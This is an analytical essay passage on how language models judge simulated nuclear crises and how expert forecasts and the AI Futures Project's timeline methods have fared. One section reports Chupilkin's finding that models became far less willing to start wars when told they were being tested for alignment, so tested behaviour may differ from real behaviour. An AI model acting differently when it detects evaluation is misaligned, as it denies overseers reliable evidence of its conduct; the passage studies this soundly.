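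### Fluent reasoning, winning and good judgment

Payne's study can seem to be evidence that the models reason fluently about strategy, that some of them beat others, and that they judge crises well. The evidence for fluency is good. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it specific to the opponent and the state of the game. The prompts asked the models on every turn to assess their opponent's credibility and predict its next move, although Payne describes the reasoning as spontaneous. Fluency can also come from memory. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

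The win rates show which of the three models did better under these rules, but not whether any of them played well, since one of them would win even if all three played badly. The contest included no human players and no simple program of the kind that outperformed many of the models running simulated companies. A program that always chose a step slightly above its opponent's last move might have done well.

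A leader can also win the simulation without judging well. The score counts territory, so a leader can win by destroying a city, and the deaths affect the score only through the damage to each side's forces. A validator can check a plan, and events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but there is no comparable check on decisions in a nuclear crisis, because no two great powers have ever fought a nuclear war. Even a real crisis that ended peacefully doesn't prove that its leaders judged well, since they may have been lucky.

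A game's designer can make an answer correct by setting the goal, but people may still reject that answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory without any risk of retaliation, so by the rules it was never a mistake. In one version the nuclear power was already certain to win, yet GPT-5.2 still recommended launching in all 30 runs of the English prompt, which few people would call good judgment.

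### Comparisons with people

Another possible standard for judging models' choices is what experts would do. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating a team's discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

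GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts most, although it was the oldest and weakest of the three models. Agreement shows only that a model behaves like the experts, not that it is a skilled strategist, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action. The models also imitated people poorly in one respect, since their choices didn't change significantly when the researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath.

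A more recent study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026), compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of graduate students rather than experts. The models and students received the same briefings and options in four simulations, one of them about Taiwan. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students about 17–33% of the time. In the second round, when events had begun to unfold, the models may have agreed with the students no more often than chance.

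Solopova and colleagues found that the models' explanations stressed cooperation and stability, with little reasoning about an adversary. The models Payne tested reasoned about their adversary constantly, probably in part because the prompts required it.

### The same crisis in other words

Good judgment requires making the same decision when given the same facts, and researchers can test for this without knowing which decision is right. If a model launches a strike when the prompt is in English but holds back when the same prompt is in Japanese, at least one of those decisions is wrong.

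Touchent found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often it launched in 30 runs of each version:

| Position of the nuclear power | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the winning position, Claude launched in 37% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, and in 93% when the prompt told it to reason in English. Without either instruction, it launched in 40%, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate, even though that instruction looks redundant in an English prompt.

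Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese, and its launch rate in the winning position fell from 53% to 13%. Five of the nine models showed no such effect, but they launched in most runs whatever the language, so their consistency was not a sign of better judgment.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. When the prompt also told the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, their average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 became less willing to go to war.

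The sentence also changed which factor influenced the ratings most. Without it, that factor was the chance of success for 17 of the models, while with it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. This is a problem for every study of simulated crises, because a model that recognizes a test may decide differently in a real crisis. The problem isn't limited to older models, since those tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the models in the other crisis studies.

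### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test of consistency. It has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues expanded these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

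In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed for only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, but the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions, so the order of the options probably explains little of the disagreement.

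Models are also inconsistent when they answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five earlier models this way, and the answers to the same crisis differed in substance as well as phrasing.

Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily inconsistent, since states have different nuclear doctrines, which the models often referred to. The added sentences said that the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. When the suggested strike was strategic, these sentences increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7.

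Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, far less often than Payne's results might suggest. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8–22% depending on the model. Each scenario ends after one decision, before the opponent reacts, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would respond well if its threat failed.

Jensen and colleagues have no correct answers or human answers to compare with the models' answers. They explain that even experts can disagree starkly, so a fair human baseline would need many people. Experts might also change their answers if they saw the same scenario five times, and without testing this, nobody can say how unusual the models' inconsistency is.

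A government could reduce random variation by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Repetition wouldn't remove the effect of a prompt's language or wording, because that effect pushes every answer in the same direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios. But in Chupilkin's experiment, the sentence about testing changed this model's answers more than any other's, lowering its average willingness to start a war from 26.8 to almost zero.

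## Surveys of experts and how their forecasts have fared

Tests can measure only existing AI systems, and no series of measurements tracks strategic ability over time, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. Researchers can still ask people when AI will do strategic work, why they think so and how sure they are, and then check the answers once the forecast date has passed.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

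For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition includes strategic work by implication, but none of the survey's 39 specific tasks involved running an organization. The closest were games with opponents, such as StarCraft and poker.

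The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had put the 50% date at 2060, so the date moved 13 years earlier in one year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT's release between the last two surveys may explain much of the change. The wider sample in 2023, which drew on six venues instead of two, probably wasn't the cause, because researchers from the new venues held similar opinions.

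The surveys don't fully support the consistent shift towards earlier dates that Sarma and colleagues describe. A survey from 2012–13 put the 50% date around mid-century, roughly a decade earlier than the surveys of 2016 and 2022 did.

### Wording, pooling and who answers

The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the passing of that year. Some researchers gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success, while others gave the chance of success within a set number of years. A separate group answered questions about occupations instead of tasks.

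| Question in 2023 | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, naming years for set probabilities | 2040 |
| Every task, naming probabilities for set years | 2057 |
| Every task, both versions combined | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2116 |

Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast dates for the two are almost 70 years apart. Respondents asked about jobs first had to think about particular ones, such as surgeon, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Perhaps people also think that a job involves more than its separate tasks, such as deciding which tasks are worth doing. If so, the later date is more relevant to strategic work.

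The 2047 date also depends on how the researchers pooled the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three estimates, averaged the curves year by year and found where the average crossed 50%. If one respondent were certain that the machines would arrive in 2030 and another that they would arrive in 2100, the average curve would give a 50% chance of arrival by any year in between, which neither believes. Similarly, the 10% chance by 2027 could mean that most respondents saw a small chance or that a tenth of them were nearly certain.

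Forecasts also depend on who answers the survey. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through the social network X and a newsletter about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for almost the same definition. Some of the difference may reflect another year of progress, but people who follow AI forecasting closely enough to join such a survey are not a random sample.

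### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to reduce these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three waves. The 339 experts were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

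Each monthly wave has five or six questions, each with background data and a precise rule for deciding the answer. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, panelists usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecast. They also explain their reasoning. Experts typically spend 44 minutes on each survey and earn about $167, with prizes for accuracy.

Respondents differed from the target group of invited experts. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of respondents. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the target group but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving overrepresented groups less weight, and the main results barely changed. However, weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, and the lab employees who answered may think differently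 from those who didn't.

Murphy and colleagues also separated two kinds of uncertainty that a pooled forecast mixes together:

Total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' average forecasts

The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The pooled forecast had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, with 53% of the variance coming from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the rest from disagreement between experts. That implies a standard deviation of about 16 points within a typical forecast and 15 between experts. Across all such questions, each source contributed about half of the variance. Recruiting more experts would make the panel's average more precise but wouldn't resolve their disagreements.

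Surveying the same people twice helps separate changes in opinion from changes in who responded. In the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of past technologies, with electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts of eight-hour software tasks

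The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Two questions concerned METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an agent completes successfully 80% of the time. Panelists predicted when it would reach eight hours and how long it would be at the end of 2026.

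| Group | Median year for an eight-hour horizon | Median horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That figure already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

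The forecasts look cautious even without that result. METR's slowest estimate of the trend is a doubling every 196 days. At that rate from the survey's opening, the horizon would have reached 3.7 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 131 days, it would have reached 5.8 hours. Starting from METR's May figure, the horizon would reach eight hours between November 2026 and the end of January 2027 at these two rates. An expert who expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030 must have foreseen a sharp slowdown or doubted that METR could measure a horizon that long.

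That doubt would have been reasonable, because METR's suite contains few long tasks. The May result is therefore good evidence that the panel's forecasts for 2026 were too low, but weak evidence about how far the horizon is from eight hours.

### Few questions about management or strategy

The eighth wave also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a category that includes strategists. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

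The experts' forecast of 2050 is the closest LEAP has to a date for strategic ability, and it is 20 years later than their forecast for eight-hour software tasks. But a system can meet the definition used for the 2050 forecast while failing at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. If choosing a firm's direction is less than a tenth of an executive's tasks, AI could meet the definition without being able to do it.

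Another question in that wave was whether AI would make people better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. About 58% of experts and 37% of the public expected people to get better. AI could improve people's decisions without being able to replace them, so these answers provide little evidence about whether it could do strategic work itself.

The next two waves moved further from planning and strategy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime, authoritarianism and restrictions on releasing models. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the wave that ended on July 7, covers health, economic growth, the value of AI to its users and life satisfaction. Neither reports a question about when AI will plan, manage or make strategic decisions as well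 as people do.

Panelists in an earlier wave answered a question more relevant to strategic work, predicting when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2032. Such companies would need AI to do a great deal of work, but their employees might still make every strategic decision.

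### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

LEAP asked panelists to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predict what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid description, AI outcompetes every human software engineer, completes years of research in days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. The experts' average for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this, one of LEAP's headline results, as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question didn't ask for a probability.

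Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, compared the result to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expert would answer about 23% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%), more than twice the probability. Another expert might give the same answer because they are sure that events will be ambiguous and divide the panel. Some panelists probably answered as if the question had asked for a probability, so nobody can work out afterwards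 what the 23% means.

The institute chose this design because no official statistic will show whether progress was rapid, and a vote gives it a result to score the forecasts against. It could have avoided the confusion by also asking each person directly for their probability, even if nobody could score the answers.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't overturn the wider finding that these experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do, because the experts' median forecast of 2050 for general intelligence also supports it.

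The scenario descriptions may also have influenced the answers. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and calling this much progress "slow" may have made faster progress seem more normal.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis predicted what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be as of the end of 2025. The table shows the median forecasts.

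| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

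The RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts were almost exactly right, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was seven points too high. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate, at 20 points too low. Some forecasters ignored the existing trend and relied on their impression that the tasks were hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

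Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% doubled the error, which means the forecasters underestimated the top scores on two of the five benchmarks by more than ten points.

The forecasters also had help from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that about two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after the announcement. Epoch AI doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple extrapolation of each benchmark's trend, so the results don't show whether human judgment improved on extrapolation.

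The same forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which should have been $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to at most triple, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

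### Forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's own record on benchmarks is worse so far. In a wave that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The experts' forecast was wrong, but the jump in ability may be smaller than it looks. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With five successes out of 15, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, which just includes the experts' median forecast.

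Experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI in earlier studies too. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). These forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. One surprising event can't establish that forecasters are biased, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but the institute found that they also underestimated AI on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

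LEAP's panelists also predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Their median forecasts, published in February 2026, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, which is still short of beating the score. Wilson at Metaculus found professional forecasters still slightly ahead in the summer, though not significantly. The superforecasters' date may therefore be about right, while the other two look late.

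Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many panelists who chose early dates doubted that the milestone would mean much. One noted that with enough AI entries, some system would eventually beat a fixed human score by chance. A forecaster can therefore be right about the date of a benchmark result and still consider the result weak evidence of judgment.

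In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he judges that they are close. He had doubted that language models could produce new insights at the limits of human knowledge, and dropped that objection once they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the question, but his earlier scepticism makes his change of mind more informative.

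In January 2026, a forecaster expected AI's 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and saw only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* explains why the forecaster, who had since joined METR, raised the estimate to over 100 hours within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours.

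The new estimate may be too high, as people who have just been surprised can overcorrect. It is also far beyond what METR can reliably measure. The post questions whether such horizons mean much. A team can divide a month-long project into parts, whereas a person debugging one fault has to keep the whole problem in mind. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much larger projects by having some copies manage others.

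The forecaster doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Dividing the project is more like strategic work than coding is, because someone has to decide what the project needs before anyone has built it, and change the division when a part turns out differently than expected.

### From benchmark scores to strategic work

The accuracy of forecasters in the AI Futures Project's survey doesn't show whether high-level machine intelligence will arrive by 2030 or later. The project notes that the forecasters overall were about right on benchmarks and expected it by 2030, which might "naively" suggest that the world is on course for it. But those who expected it by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

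Epoch AI explains how both groups could agree on benchmark scores. People may expect high-level machine intelligence later because they expect scores to rise slowly, or because they think an AI with high scores could still be unable to do much of the work. RE-Bench, for instance, gives an agent a self-contained problem with quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge programs and many tasks running at once. Strategic work differs even more from the benchmark, because the goal is vague and competitors react.

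Economists disagree in a similar way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how quickly it would arrive. Better forecasts of benchmark scores would therefore not resolve most of that disagreement.

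People who underestimated AI's progress in programming may also be underestimating its progress in strategy, but the first error doesn't establish the second. The revenue result shows that forecasters can underestimate AI's commercial success as well as its test scores. However, customers pay for many kinds of help, including programming, so revenue doesn't show whether AI can choose a company's direction. Errors on programming and mathematics are a good reason to treat any late date for strategic ability as uncertain, but they aren't evidence for a particular earlier date.

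Forecasters can improve at predicting benchmarks because they soon find out how wrong they were. They get almost no such feedback on their forecasts of strategic ability. Hogarth and colleagues call such settings wicked learning environments. A survey could provide some feedback by asking, for example, whether any model will earn more than experienced managers, on average over many runs of a named company simulation, by the end of 2027. The simulation's designers would first have to find out how much experienced managers earn in the simulation.

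## The AI Futures Project's timeline forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes dates by which AI could match top experts at nearly everything, including strategy. These forecasts come from a model of how AI might speed up its own development. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding, takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, all within 2027.

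### From automated coding to top experts

The forecasts pass through three milestones:

1. **Automated Coder.** A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.
3. **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

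Getting from the first to the second takes what the group calls research taste, the judgment to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret their results. A company with unlimited code would still waste its computing power if it ran the wrong experiments. The group estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's.

The step from the second milestone to the third relies on a feedback loop, in which AI systems that do AI research build better ones. If the first of many equal improvements takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before (6 months, then 3, and so on), any number of them fit into 24 months. More generally, if the first takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, the total time stays below T/(1 − r) when r is below 1. With T at 12 and r at 0.9, that limit is 120 months. When r is 1 or more, the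 total time has no limit, so only a finite number of improvements fit into any fixed period.

Better AI gets more research done, which raises r. But the remaining ideas may be harder to find, and testing them takes computing power that AI can't quickly produce, both of which lower r. Disagreement about this runaway progress, commonly called an "intelligence explosion", is largely about r.

### The coding speedup calculation

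Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on August 16, give a simple way to estimate when the first milestone will arrive. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the part that AI contributes is uplift minus one. The calculation assumes that this quantity grows exponentially:

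Months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which AI would count as an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows what happens when one or two of these values change:

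| Values | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Both changes | 4.95 | 17 | January 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

The alternative values come from the update. The 3.5-month doubling time is a corrected estimate from Anthropic's staff surveys, and 32x is the threshold in the group's full model. The 4x uplift is the average in an April 2026 Anthropic survey, and 1.04x is the bottom of the range in a METR study. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join that study.

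The present uplift matters most, since changing it from 1.04x to 4x moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years, but it is poorly measured. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a true 4x uplift, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours' work in every hour, and calls this very unlikely. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the rise in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

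The doubling time also comes from staff surveys. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 1.25x with one model and 4x with another about seven months later, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. It argues that employees who always exaggerate by the same proportion would distort the level of uplift but not its growth rate. That is true for consistent exaggeration, but the two surveys differ. The first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later poll.

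Records of work done offer a partial check. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Still, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that standard economic models put the uplift for researchers above 2x. Kwa reasons that if coding had been half the job and nothing else could go faster, a sensible company would at most have doubled its code, because any additional code would have been useless. A commenter on Kwa's post replied that when code is easier to produce, people can test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

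### Time horizons and revenue

The group's original method extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI reaches the horizon the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and METR's longest 80% horizon in May was 3.1 hours. Growing from 3.1 hours to 2,000 takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2029.

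The speedup calculation gives a date one year earlier. The time-horizon method can match that date only if the time horizon doubles faster as AI improves, and the group admits that people disagree strongly about how much faster to expect. The group also isn't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

The third method uses revenue, which measures what customers will pay for AI. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on a general index of AI capability. The group guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the milestone. If the guess were ten times today's revenue, a company growing tenfold a year would reach it in 12 months. At the five- to sevenfold annual growth the group now expects, it would take 14 to 17 months.

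Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on other factors besides capability, such as how much computing power a company devotes to its customers. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and made up a rising share of the total. Such a shift can raise the combined rate even if neither company's growth speeds up.

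### Three answers that agree

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed independently, and became slightly more confident in the forecast. He says he guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce.

The agreement between the three methods deserves some weight, because staff opinions, customers' payments and timed software tasks are prone to different errors. But the methods are less independent than they look. The same three people chose the inputs for each, including a threshold that nobody can observe yet, and they already had dates in mind. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have favoured inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple speedup calculation before setting his own inputs. In the full model, all three methods also use the same assumptions about how fast AI capability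 will grow.

The three dates also rest on overlapping data, much of it about Anthropic. Claude models had the longest time horizons on METR's chart, Anthropic's employees supplied the main speedup figures, and Anthropic's growth influenced the revenue estimates. If Anthropic's progress in early 2026 was a temporary burst, all three dates are too early.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the sources of progress

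The index in the revenue method is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Like ForecastBench's adjusted scores, it allows for some tests being easier than others. The index uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and steepness a for each benchmark:

Expected score = σ(a(C − D))

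Here σ is the curve from METR's formula, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In August the AI Futures Project put the leading model's capability at 161, with growth of 15 points a year.

The group's model assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute counts both the computing power used to train a model and improvements in method that get more from the same power. If developers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold with the same hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that such improvements raised effective compute about sixfold each year.

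On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

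This supports the argument for a feedback loop, because AI can write a better training program much sooner than anyone can build a data centre. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments limit progress, a thousand extra AI researchers sharing the same chips will add little.

### How the forecasts moved

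*AI 2027* depicts somewhat faster progress than the group's central forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and that other members expected it later. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that a fifth of possible futures would move faster.

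| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates in the table are medians. News outlets widely reported the longer forecast of December 2025 as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, retelling a report in *The Guardian*, noted that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction. It also quoted Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many people had pushed back their forecasts as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. Kokotajlo replied that the group's forecasts had been later than 2027 from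 the start and were now a little later.

By April the forecasts were moving earlier again, mainly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than the forecasters expected. Forecasters should respond to evidence in both directions, but shifts of two years later and then two years earlier show that the dates are unlikely to be accurate to the nearest year.

The group also compares its AI 2027 scenario with actual events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

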